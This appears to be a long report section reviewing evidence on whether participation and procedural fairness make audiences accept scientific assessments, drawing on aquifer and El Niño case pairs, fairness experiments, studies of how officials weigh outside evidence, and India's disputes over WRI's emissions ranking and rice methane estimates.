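Some of the best evidence that process matters comes from pairs of places that faced similar problems. One pair lies above the High Plains Aquifer, which farmers across the American Great Plains use to irrigate wheat, corn and cotton. By the end of the twentieth century, there were growing signs that they were pumping too much groundwater.

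In south-west Nebraska, a water management district covering several counties has worked since the 1970s with the county extension agent, who links local farmers with the state university. Together they coordinate computer modelling of the aquifer, as Cash and colleagues describe. Farmers and state officials supply the questions, such as what would happen to the water level if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey do the complex modelling and have their work peer reviewed. University researchers add the economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measure the local wells.

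The district's manager and the extension agent carry questions and results between these groups, and both answer to more than one side. A locally elected board can hire and fire the manager, who must also follow state regulations. Another local board hires the agent, who also answers to a university department. Researchers use the term "boundary organisation" for a body that works between experts and decision makers and answers to both.

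By the late 1990s, managers in several Texas districts had realised that they needed to limit pumping, but they had few links with university researchers, the Geological Survey or state officials. They had no models to help them persuade local farmers that limits were worthwhile, or work out which limits would do most good. At the end of the decade they began to build the relationships that Nebraska already had.

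The comparison is good evidence for having an intermediary, but weaker evidence about legitimacy. Cash and colleagues say the Texas managers lacked "credible and salient information". They do not report that Texan farmers found an existing assessment unfair, and there was hardly an assessment to judge. They also report no measurements of what Nebraska's farmers believed, but infer from how people made and used the Nebraska models that these passed all three thresholds. The two states also differ in other ways. Texas, for example, has a strong tradition of treating groundwater as the landowner's property, which could make people there less willing to accept limits, whatever the models showed.

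### The Pacific and southern Africa

The second pair concerns El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. In 1994 the US weather and ocean agency, the universities of Hawaii and Guam, and water, farming and emergency agencies set up a centre to forecast El Niño's effects on Pacific islands with ties to the United States. The centre's staff met local managers regularly and asked what they needed to know. Managers sent in their own rainfall and river measurements and in return got forecasts for places they knew, such as a particular river or one side of an island. The agency in Washington funded the centre, but local managers could stop working with it if they found its forecasts useless.

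Southern Africa had no equivalent. IRI, an institute at Columbia University in New York, had begun to do some of the work with money from the same US agency, but it struggled as a foreign organisation. Cash and colleagues quote another study's advice that IRI should work more with local institutions, which could "legitimate applications more than IRI may be able to". Farmers in the region were getting forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, and might not have been able to act on them anyway.

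Only the remark about the foreign institute concerns legitimacy. A farmer who gets a forecast after planting, or who cannot afford different seed, will ignore it even if she thinks the forecasters are fair. The Pacific centre also served a much smaller population and had American funding and American universities nearby. So the forecasts might have gone unused in southern Africa even with a well-run boundary organisation there.

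A comparison within one country would remove some of these differences. Anthony Patt made one for the Harvard project when he studied why some farmers in Zimbabwe used El Niño forecasts when planting and others did not. Cash's work on the aquifer has a similar advantage over the El Niño pair, because its farmers at least shared a national government and a water source.

### Poland and Bulgaria

The third pair is closer to the usual idea of an assessment, a study that experts write for governments. In the 1990s, Poland and Bulgaria were both preparing to adopt the European Union's environmental laws. *Structure and influence of international assessments* (Andonova, 2006) compared how people in the two countries responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. According to Clark and colleagues' summary of the chapter, the responses differed, and Andonova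 attributed this to how the assessors had worked, from collecting the data to producing the final reports.

*Doing is Believing*, an earlier paper on the same two countries, focuses on economic assessments of the EU's air-quality laws. Cleaner air costs some industries far more than others, so the people who had to accept the figures had conflicting interests. The paper argues that in such cases acceptance depends critically on broad political consultation while the experts are still at work. It adds that adequate participation is often hard to achieve, because it requires institutions that can involve the relevant audiences while keeping the expertise separate from the politics.

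This is the most relevant of the three pairs for legitimacy, because both countries had assessments to accept or reject and the assessors had made them differently. But VanDeveer offers a rival explanation from the same part of Europe in *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, which examines how countries in transition from communism responded to assessments under the treaty on cross-border air pollution. He suggests that their officials mainly learned from these assessments where the big players in European environmental politics were heading. An official who hoped her country would join the European Union had good reason to pay attention, whether or not she thought the assessors had listened to it.

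VanDeveer's explanation does not fully account for a difference between Poland and Bulgaria, since both received signals from the same European institutions. It could if the two governments had different reasons to care about those signals. Poland joined the European Union in 2004 and Bulgaria in 2007, so the signals may have seemed more urgent to the Polish government. Both explanations could also be partly right. Politics may have determined whether officials opened the report, and consultation may have affected whether they believed it.

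In the same project, Wendy Torrance examined why a 1985 climate assessment made at Villach, Austria, transformed the debate when earlier ones had not. According to Clark and colleagues, she and VanDeveer both largely credit changes in the political context. Another of the project's chapters examines why assessments centred on Europe and North America had so much influence on worldwide negotiations about long-lasting toxic chemicals. Their influence suggests that an assessment doesn't always need wide participation to be influential.

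### How strong is the evidence?

As its leaders acknowledged, the project was better suited to finding ideas than to testing them. After the first round of research suggested that salience and legitimacy mattered as well as credibility, the researchers went back to their own cases to look for all three more systematically. This was a sensible way to develop the idea, but the same cases could not also test it independently, because cases that suggest an idea will usually fit it.

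The project also relied heavily on failures. According to Eckley, its members found it much easier to agree on which assessments had been ineffective than to define effectiveness, so they asked what had gone wrong and sorted the answers into three groups. But failures alone cannot show what causes failure. For example, finding that audiences considered 15 of 20 ignored assessments unfair would not show that unfairness caused them to be ignored, because audiences might also have considered 15 of 20 influential assessments unfair. The paired cases are more convincing because each pair includes a success, but there are only three pairs, and several things differed at once within each.

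Two of the four subjects that Cash and colleagues studied add little to the test. One included a programme in which crop scientists and farmers bred new varieties together, but it was too recent for anyone to know its effects. On the other, fisheries, the evidence that reform had helped came from preliminary interviews.

Influence is also hard to measure. In Maine and Hawaii, projections of rising sea levels had little direct effect on coastal policy, but over time they contributed to changes in how each state dealt with its coast. A researcher who stopped after two years might have counted the projections as failures.

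Circular reasoning is a more serious danger. If researchers decide that an assessment was legitimate because governments acted on it, they cannot use its legitimacy to explain why governments acted. Eckley's definition of legitimacy as "political acceptability or perceived fairness" comes close to this. Perceived fairness might cause a government to accept an assessment, but political acceptability is not much different from acceptance.

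The concepts can be hard to apply even to a well-documented case. Heink and colleagues (2015) discuss the difficulties in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*. In the cod dispute, for example, the inshore fishermen said that the scientists had used only offshore data. This complaint was about fairness, because the scientists had ignored one group's evidence, and also about accuracy, because they had left out data that pointed to a decline. Cash and colleagues acknowledge the accuracy problem but treat fairness as primary. Another researcher could reasonably do the opposite, and would then count the case as evidence for the importance of credibility.

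Almost two decades later, Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, asked whether the framework was still useful given new digital technology, stronger demands for equity and a "post-truth world", and tentatively concluded that it was. In the published reviews, one reviewer warned that the paper could read as "an uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework". The reviewer also questioned the hope that people will accept findings if the process is open and the science well explained, because people's values affect how they treat scientific information.

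Cash and Belloy replied that they had added some acknowledgement of critiques. They also proposed hypotheses, for example, that closer links between local and global work would raise all three qualities and lead to more action. When another reviewer asked how to test these, they added outlines for further research, including more comparative case studies. They defend the framework as a guide for practitioners and for further research, but they do not test it.

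Other writers sometimes state the claim with more confidence than the evidence allows. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a review for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce write that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy "determine whether [evidence] is used". They cite the 2003 article by Cash and colleagues, which made a weaker claim. The stronger wording has a precedent in *Information as Influence*, where Clark, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the three beliefs "determine" whether an audience changes its mind.

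The case studies make it plausible that people are more likely to use an assessment if they helped set its questions and supplied some of its data. They do not show how much of this comes from a sense of fairness, because people who take part early also get more relevant answers, understand them better and have more reason to trust the data. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to give people the same finding from processes that differ only in how fairly they treat those people. This is almost impossible with real assessments but fairly easy in an experiment.

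## Does having a say make people accept an assessment?

Having a say usually makes people think a process was fairer. It does much less to make them accept a result they dislike, and researchers have hardly tested whether it makes people believe a finding. Much of the evidence comes from experiments, but most of these are about decisions, such as whether a town should ban begging, not assessments.

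### Being heard by an authority

Psychologists use the word "voice" for a chance to tell whoever is in charge what one thinks. In an experiment, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) set students a goal for a piece of work. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the goal, others only once it was final, and the rest not at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure the fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

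People therefore seem to value being heard partly for its own sake, not only for the chance of a better result, so organisers who invite comments on a finished report might gain some perceived legitimacy without earning it.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and the courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Their opinion of these authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

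Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples from this kind of research in *An integrative framework*. People's satisfaction with a result depended more on whether the result was fair, while their opinion of the institution depended more on the procedure. The procedure mattered most to people who had done badly. If that holds for assessments, a fair procedure should help most with audiences who get bad news.

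Having a say may not make people accept an assessment, though. A driver who argues with a police officer deals with the authority in person, but someone who hears about a climate change assessment is one of millions and has never met the assessors.

### The National Research Council's review

In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the effects of public participation in environmental assessments and decisions. It judged the results by their quality, their legitimacy and how much they built people's capacity to take part in future. The committee's chapter on the evidence, *The Effects of Public Participation*, concludes that more participation is associated with better results on average, but that participation can also leave things worse than a more closed process would have.

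The committee found only a few experiments with random assignment, so it relied mainly on comparisons between real cases. It gave little weight to single case reports, and it warned that researchers who like participation may be more inclined to study it. Surveys of participants are also subject to what the committee calls a halo effect, in which someone who enjoyed the meetings may also rate the final report's science highly.

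In two of the comparisons, people's opinions improved but their behaviour did not:

- Laura Langbein compared eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with the affected parties and six that it had made in the usual way. She surveyed 152 participants, who rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 points. The negotiated rules still led to just as many lawsuits.
- Other researchers compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness, but they cooperated less in practice. The committee suggests that the programme may have attracted the estuaries with the hardest problems.

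The type of participation also seems to matter. In a set of 239 cases, researchers rated over 90 per cent of the negotiations and mediations as highly successful, compared with fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings and hearings. But the smaller groups in the negotiations and mediations sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward people or issues, so people outside those groups may have considered the results less successful.

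The committee thought studies of assessments were unusually consistent in finding that broad participation increases an assessment's influence on policy. But its main source was the Harvard project, so the review does not independently confirm the project's conclusions. In another chapter, the National Academies' *Context*, the committee says participation succeeds for largely the same reasons in assessments as in decisions, though it acknowledges that nobody had compared the two directly. Participants in the US National Assessment of climate change, one of the most ambitious attempts at broad participation, gave it an average grade of a high C or low B. They generally liked the idea but thought the assessment had too little money.

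The committee asked for more experiments, and political scientists have since run many.

### When other people take part

Most people who hear about a large assessment took no part in it, so organisers need to know whether telling them that others did makes them more likely to accept the assessment.

In one of the few experiments available to the committee, Arvai (2003, *Using Risk Communication to Disclose the Outcome of a Participatory Decision‐Making Process*) surveyed 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Everyone read the same information about the risks and benefits. One group read that NASA had relied on expert knowledge, and the other read that it had relied equally on experts and active public participation. The second group was more supportive of the decision, the way NASA had made it, and similar future missions.

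Participants in Arvai's study were more satisfied with the process than with the decision. Arvai concluded that it may be premature to treat wider acceptance as the aim of participation, and that better decisions may be a stronger reason to involve people.

*Process vs. Outcome* (Werner and Marien, 2020) reports on 12 experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In one of them, 796 Dutch adults watched a cartoon about a town deciding whether to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees. In one version, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the plan and the town followed their majority. In the other, the council decided alone. The centre opened in both versions, but viewers rated the process fairer by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the residents had taken part.

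Participation raised perceived fairness in all 12 experiments. According to the appendix of *Process vs. Outcome*, the gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, or about 0.4 to 1.6 points on the seven-point scale that people used. These figures may overstate the effect of consultation, because many of the Swedish experiments gave people a direct vote, which few assessors would offer.

The effect also appears outside Europe. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, asked 2,083 South Korean adults about plans to build a park and to merge local schools. Those who read that the local government had first consulted a citizens' forum rated the process more legitimate, whether or not they liked the plan. The gain was much larger among people who distrusted elites, and minimal among those who did not. Kim and colleagues cite an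 Irish study by Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024) as further evidence that such forums raise perceived legitimacy.

These experiments may partly measure how much people dislike being shut out. In the Dutch cartoon, some residents had called for a forum and the council refused to hold one. In the Korean experiment, the comparison group read that officials had decided without public participation. An assessment panel that never mentions participation, and that nobody has asked to consult the public, might lose less acceptance by working alone.

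Taking part may also matter more than hearing that others did. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, a field experiment by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2012) found that people considered decisions more legitimate when they could take part directly than when representatives or experts decided. People who only hear about a forum react in different ways. *Where the grass is always greener* (2022) studies these outsiders and links their views to the forum's design, its topic and their own familiarity with forums in general.

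### Fairness and acceptance

Nine of the 12 experiments in *Process vs. Outcome* came from Esaiasson's Swedish team. The team also asked people how willing they were to accept the decision and comply with it, and participation had a much smaller effect on these answers.

In the largest of these experiments, 1,001 Swedish adults read that their municipality had decided either to ban begging or to allow it. Some read that residents had made the decision in a referendum, and others that local politicians had made it. The effects below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

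| | Perceived fairness | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of politicians | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Getting the decision one wanted | +0.26 | +0.42 |

The referendum made the process seem fairer, and people who considered the process fairer were more willing to accept the decision. But neither link was strong enough for the referendum to make much difference to acceptance. Moving from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top went with a rise of 0.47 in acceptance. The referendum moved people only 0.12 of the way, so the expected gain was:

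**0.12 × 0.47 ≈ 0.06.**

A small effect in the opposite direction cancelled more than half of this. The remaining 0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero.

The bottom row of the table shows that people who got the decision they wanted rated the same process 0.26 fairer than people who did not. Surveys can therefore mislead, because a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance could arise mainly from people rating a process as fairer when they like its result. This supports the suspicion that a government may call an assessment unfair because it dislikes the conclusion.

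As in the begging experiment, getting the preferred result increased acceptance more than the procedure did in each of the team's 27 other experiments. Arnesen (2017), in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, also found in two survey experiments that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it was the one they wanted.

Another of the Swedish experiments is closer to an assessment because experts made the decision. The researchers gave each school class real money, about $290 on average, that could go to Doctors Without Borders or a class party. Only some classes could discuss the options before the experts chose. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by only about 0.02. With 118 pupils, the experiment could have missed a true gain in acceptance of up to about 0.10, but probably not a much larger one.

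Werner and Marien draw a more hopeful conclusion from much of the same data. They argue that critics judge participation against an ideal in which losers are as content as winners, when it should be compared with ordinary politics, where losers are often unhappy too. The begging experiment supports them on fairness, since the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among people who disliked the decision and by only 0.06 among people who liked it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe this pattern, but none of the other experiments clearly showed it.

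People who dislike a result give some credit for a fair process, but they are not much more willing to go along with the result. An assessment body that reports every year might still benefit if each fair process slightly improves people's opinion of it, because the gains could build up over time. An experiment about a single decision would miss them.

### Asking people and then ignoring them

Asking for people's views and then overriding them can backfire. In another of the Swedish school experiments, 210 pupils voted on what to do with their class's money. In some classes the experimenters respected the vote, and in others they sided with the losers and made everyone vote again. Acceptance was 0.14 higher when they respected the vote, the largest effect of any procedural change in the team's experiments with real money.

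In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) tested the same idea with 3,102 people in Belgium. A citizens' panel increased political support when the government adopted all its recommendations, but support was lower than with no panel when the government rejected them.

In surveys from the German state of Baden-Württemberg in 2021 and 2022, people who had taken part in a public deliberation and thought badly of both the process and the outcome trusted institutions less than people who had never taken part. But these participants may have been more distrustful to begin with.

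These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which students valued commenting even after the goal was final. Different expectations may explain this. Nobody had asked those students for advice and then acted against it. A citizens' panel that spends months on its recommendations has more reason to feel cheated. The National Academies committee repeats earlier advice that organisers should explain at the start how they will use what participants tell them.

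Assessors cannot follow all the advice they receive, since much of it conflicts, but they can give their reasons. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) found that people were more willing to accept a decision process when they could see the reasoning behind the decision. Carefully explaining a decision made in private was enough to achieve this. Letting people watch the whole process worked better only if the discussion was respectful and rational. An assessment panel might therefore do more to win acceptance by publishing an answer to each serious objection than by broadcasting its meetings live.

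### International bodies and AI

Most of these experiments concern a town or a school, where people can easily picture the decision makers. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment in four countries in different regions of the world. The researchers varied their descriptions of international bodies dealing with the economy, security and climate change. People's views of a body depended on both how it made its policies, including how fairly, and how well it performed. Fewer qualities affected people's views of the climate bodies than of the economic ones.

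*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries. People judged imaginary packages of policies on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The packages' features varied at random, which let researchers work out how much each feature mattered. People tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority, and public oversight to self-regulation by companies.

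This is mildly encouraging for the UN AI Panel, but the experiment was about who should regulate AI, not who should assess it. Someone may favor international collaboration and still reject an international panel's finding that her country's police use a dangerous system.

### Accepting a decision and believing a finding

People can accept a decision without believing the facts behind it. A fisherman may obey a quota while thinking that the scientists miscounted the cod, or he may believe the count but oppose the quota because his town needs the work. The school experiments could not separate acceptance from belief, because whether a class should give its money away is not a question of fact.

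It is also less obvious that having a say should affect belief. If the fisherman loses a fair vote on the quota, he has a reason to go along with the majority, but no new reason to think there are fewer cod. Taking part gives him a reason to believe the count only if it made the count more reliable, for example because the scientists used his catch records.

Arvai's experiment comes closest to testing belief. Arvai reports that the people who read about public participation thought the generator's risks were lower and its benefits higher than the other group did. The National Academies committee reports that the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both accounts could be right, since people can rank risks in the same order while judging each one a little smaller.

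If the first group did see less risk, there are at least two possible reasons. They may have reasonably assumed that the public had pressed NASA to make the mission safer. Or they may have felt better about the mission and so rated everything about it more favourably. The second possibility is worrying because a sentence about public participation would then make a danger seem smaller without reducing it.

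A more direct test would vary who helped produce an unwelcome finding, and ask people separately whether they believed it and whether they supported a policy based on it.

There is better evidence that people change their minds when they take part themselves. The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues have run many "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of people read balanced briefings, discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. Participants learned facts, and those who learned the most changed their opinions the most. But they were given information as well as a say, so they may have been responding to the information rather than to being heard. An international panel could also offer this experience to only a tiny fraction of the people who will hear about its report.

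## Why do people reject assessments made by outsiders?

People may reject an outside assessment because they take pride in their own group, doubt that the findings apply to them, distrust the motives of the people who made it, or dislike its conclusion. These reasons call for different responses, but they are hard to tell apart in a dispute because someone who dislikes a conclusion can object instead that outsiders wrote it. Engineers call rejection out of group pride "not invented here", which means rejecting or undervaluing knowledge because it comes from outside one's own group.

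### Fifty teams in one laboratory

The idea of a "Not Invented Here" syndrome began as folklore in research and development departments. As Katz and Allen (1980) explain in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, engineers had long believed that a team whose members stay together for several years comes to think it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field, and then ignores outsiders because it assumes they are too far behind to produce anything useful.

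Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen tested this at the research site of a large American corporation, where 345 engineers and scientists worked in 50 project groups. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the staff reported whom they had talked to about work. Nine senior managers rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average ratings, with ten groups in each row.

| Average time members had spent on the project | Performance rating |
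|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen described the pattern with a curve. If *X* is the average number of years on the project and *Y* is performance, then:

***Y* = 4.89 × *X*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*X*).**

The *X*^0.27 term rises as people learn to work together. The *e* term falls by about a tenth each year, and Katz and Allen thought this decay might come from "not invented here". The teamwork term grows at a proportional rate of 0.27/*X* a year, so growth and decay balance when 0.27/*X* = 0.10, at 2.7 years. The curve fits very well, but Katz and Allen fitted it to moving averages, which had already removed much of the scatter.

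The members' ages do not explain the decline. Among the 30 groups whose members averaged at least two and a half years on their project, performance had almost no relationship with age once Katz and Allen allowed for time on the project.

The evidence on contact with outsiders is more mixed. In those 30 groups, people who had worked together longer talked less to professionals outside the company, which fits the folklore. But their contact with suppliers, customers and the rest of the laboratory did not clearly fall. They talked less to one another, although Katz and Allen had expected members of a proud, closed team to talk among themselves more. In the groups developing products, the decline in performance had more to do with lost contact with the company's own marketing and manufacturing divisions than with lost contact with outside experts.

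Katz and Allen did not ask the engineers what they thought of other people's ideas. A bored team, or one whose members had each withdrawn into a speciality, could produce the same results, and Katz and Allen raise both possibilities. The abstract of their journal article, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline in performance to reduced communication, which need not reflect what a team believes. One detail suggests that the group does matter, because the decline in contacts appeared only when Katz and Allen sorted people by project. An individual engineer's contacts showed no clear trend with time in the job.

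Later researchers tried to understand the attitude itself. In a 2015 review, the management scholars David Antons and Frank Piller observed that people constantly cited not-invented-here syndrome without a clear account of its causes, the attitudes behind it or its consequences. They treated it as an individual's negative attitude towards outside knowledge. Piller later gave a public talk, *Not Invented Here* (Piller, 2021), about why people often reject such knowledge and what to do about it.

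Researchers can measure negative attitudes toward outside ideas with a questionnaire or with an implicit association test, in which people sort words on a screen as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "external" is paired with unpleasant words than when it is paired with pleasant ones probably has a negative attitude, whether or not she would admit it. But even a perfect measurement would not show whether the attitude is justified. An engineer may think badly of outside ideas because the last three she tried did not work.

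### Do officials discount evidence from elsewhere?

Government officials resemble the usual readers of an assessment more than engineers do, and several experiments have varied where the officials' evidence comes from. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, showed 2,079 American education officials pairs of studies about charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The officials chose the study in each pair that they would find more useful for a decision in their own district. Nakajima left out the results, so the officials could not choose a study for its conclusion.

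The officials preferred studies from places like their own. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study from the same kind of area, such as a rural one for a rural district. Each point of difference in student poverty lowered a study's chance of being chosen by 0.3 points, so a gap of 25 points lowered it by about 7.5. But the number of sites mattered more, as officials were 14 points more likely to choose a study of ten sites than a study of one.

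Nakajima also asked the officials to predict how much charter schools would raise test scores in an unnamed city. Some then saw a forecast by fellow officials, and others saw an estimate by researchers. On average they moved 25 per cent of the way towards their colleagues' figure and 36 per cent of the way towards the researchers'. If group pride were guiding them, they should have moved further towards their colleagues' figure. But the two figures differed, so the experiment changed the content as well as the source.

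Six weeks later, officials who had seen only the researchers' number gave it a weight of 7 per cent, while those who had also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers reached it gave it 20 per cent. Some people who seem to resist outside findings may therefore have forgotten them, or never understood where the numbers came from.

Officials in Brazil seemed even more open. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, lottery tickets that they could trade for the results of studies of early childhood programmes in Jamaica, Colombia and the United States. Officials would give up more tickets for a large study than a small one, but no more for one from a country closer to Brazil's level of income. About a quarter of them did not change their minds at all after seeing the results. The rest generally did,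 and as a group they were no more receptive to good news about the programmes than to bad.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited some mayors to a session about research on sending taxpayers reminder letters. One to two years later, 32 per cent of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending the letters, and attending the session had raised the likelihood of doing so by 10 percentage points. A Brazilian presenter gave the talk at a convention of the mayors' national association. The mayors may have trusted foreign research partly because people they knew had brought it to them, much as Nebraska's farmers heard about the federal government's models from their local extension agent.

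Hjort and colleagues had no comparable Brazilian study to offer, so they could not test whether officials prefer evidence from their own country. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc found that policymakers do prefer local evidence. Working with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they asked policymakers to choose between programmes for raising school enrolment. The policymakers preferred a programme with evidence from another region only if its estimated effect was 5.8 percentage points larger than that of a programme with local evidence. They would also accept an effect 5.0 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. In a Center for Global Development survey, education officials in developing countries likewise found research more convincing when it came from a relevant setting.

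The newest of these experiments, *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), found instead that officials were about as likely to recommend a programme evaluated abroad as one evaluated in their own city. It gave 1,713 American local officials tables describing pairs of programmes, with 15 facts about each, and asked which they would recommend. A large effect raised the chance of a recommendation by 28 points compared with no effect, and favourable local politics raised it by about 9 points compared with unfavourable politics.

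The most likely reason these findings differ from Nakajima's is that these officials could see the results. Spohn and colleagues found that people rated a study as better conducted and more widely applicable when it reported a large effect, even though nothing else about it had changed. An impressive result may distract readers from where it came from. The officials may also have been unusually interested in research, since fewer than 1% of those invited took part.

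The experiments suggest that officials often give less weight to evidence from elsewhere but seldom reject it. They seem mostly concerned with whether a result would hold in their own district, which is reasonable. But none of the evidence in these experiments was threatening. A Brazilian mayor has no reason to resent findings from a nursery in Jamaica, but she might resent a foreign report that blamed her town for polluting a river.

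### When nobody has rejected anything

An assessment can also go unused without anyone objecting to it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services. Most trials tested the wording of a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay a traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages and tested them on their own residents, so neither pride nor doubt about local relevance should have stopped them from using the results.

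The cities later used the tested messages in only 27 per cent of cases. They adopted 30 per cent of the messages that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of those that had done nothing or made things worse, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Whether the city had already been sending such a letter mattered far more. Cities kept the trial's version in 14 of the 21 cases where it revised an existing letter, but in only 6 of the 52 where the letter was new. Cities that dropped a new letter almost always sent nothing afterwards, whereas officials who had objected to the wording would presumably have sent a different letter. DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia, since a revised letter goes out through the existing routine, but somebody has to set up a routine for a new letter.

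City staff gave a similar explanation. When asked what would help them adopt messages that had worked, they put having their leaders make this a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. People may not like to admit that they disliked a colleague's idea, but the difference between old and new letters does not depend on self-reports.

Something similar may have happened to the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Because it stayed outside the biodiversity treaty's official process, no committee was responsible for acting on it, and even a delegate who admired it would have had no established way to use it. Before asking why an audience rejected an assessment, one should check whether anyone considered it and decided against it.

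### India and the blame for global warming

India rejected an assessment by the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington. WRI's *World Resources* report for 1990–91 ranked countries by their contribution to global warming, placing India fifth and attributing nearly half of the warming to developing countries. Many people had assumed that the warming came mainly from rich countries' use of coal and oil, and governments were about to start negotiating a climate treaty.

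Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, and in its subtitle they called the ranking a case of environmental colonialism. They argued that WRI had treated the methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like the carbon dioxide from a rich family's car. Their best-known objection, summarised in Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, was to how WRI credited countries for the emissions that oceans, forests and soils absorb. WRI had given each country credit in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most. Agarwal and Narain thought these natural sinks belonged equally to everyone, so they allocated the credit by population.

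An invented example shows how much this choice matters. North has 100 million people and emits 80 units of gas, South has 400 million people and emits 20, and nature absorbs 50 of the 100 units emitted.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80 | 20 |
| Left after a credit in proportion to emissions | 80 − 40 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Left after a credit in proportion to population | 80 − 10 = 70 | 20 − 40 = −20 |

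South causes a fifth of the build-up under WRI's method, but under Agarwal and Narain's it causes none and has 20 units to spare. When Agarwal and Narain applied their method to the real figures, India and China dropped off the list of countries contributing to the problem.

Other critics disputed WRI's data. N. S. Jodha, of a mountain research centre in Kathmandu, said in India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* (1992) that WRI had used old deforestation figures and projected rates from a single year when it should have averaged several. *A reappraisal of WRI's estimates of greenhouse gas emissions* (Pachauri, Gupta and Mehra, 1992) also re-examined the numbers.

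### How much methane comes from Indian rice?

A related dispute concerned methane emissions from India's rice fields, which scientists could measure on site. Flooded rice fields emit a lot of methane because microbes in waterlogged soil produce it. According to Down To Earth's *CO2?* (2008), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1990 that India's fields emitted 37.8 million tonnes a year, a figure it had extrapolated from fields in Europe and the United States.

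Indian scientists already had a much lower figure, which they had reported at IPCC meetings. *Methane budget from paddy fields in India* (Parashar, 1994) acknowledges that this figure came from limited data, so in 1991 the National Physical Laboratory in Delhi organised a measurement campaign with other institutes and universities. The campaign covered most of the country's main rice-growing regions, and the results appeared in a 1996 article with the same title. Much later, the environment minister gave the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, an official figure for 2007, which converts to about 3.3 million tonnes of methane.

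| Estimate for Indian rice fields | Million tonnes of methane a year |
|---|---|
| US EPA, 1990 | 37.8 |
| Early Indian measurements | about 3 |
| Indian national campaign, 1996 | about 4.0 |
| Indian government, for 2007 | about 3.3 |

The American estimate was therefore roughly ten times too high. A decade of Indian measurements, reported in *Scientific basis for establishing country greenhouse gas estimates for rice-based agriculture* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2002), helps to explain why. Over a season, a continuously flooded field gave off about 15.3 grams of methane per square metre. A field that dried out once gave off 6.9 grams, and one that dried out several times gave off 2.2. Many Indian fields dry out, and their soils contain only low to medium amounts of the organic carbon that methane-producing microbes feed on.

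By a rough calculation, the EPA's figure of 37.8 million tonnes was far too high. India grows rice on about 42 million hectares. If every field stayed flooded all season and gave off 15.3 grams per square metre, the total would be about 6.4 million tonnes. To reach the EPA's figure, the average field would have to give off 90 grams per square metre, nearly six times as much as a continuously flooded one.

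Some doubts remain about the low figure. India Environment Portal's *High carbon in paddy fields questions India's methane emission levels* points out that West Bengal's soils are richer in carbon and that the state's 6 million hectares of rice emit nearly a million tonnes of methane. But even if all of India's rice fields emitted at that rate, the total would be only about 7 million tonnes.

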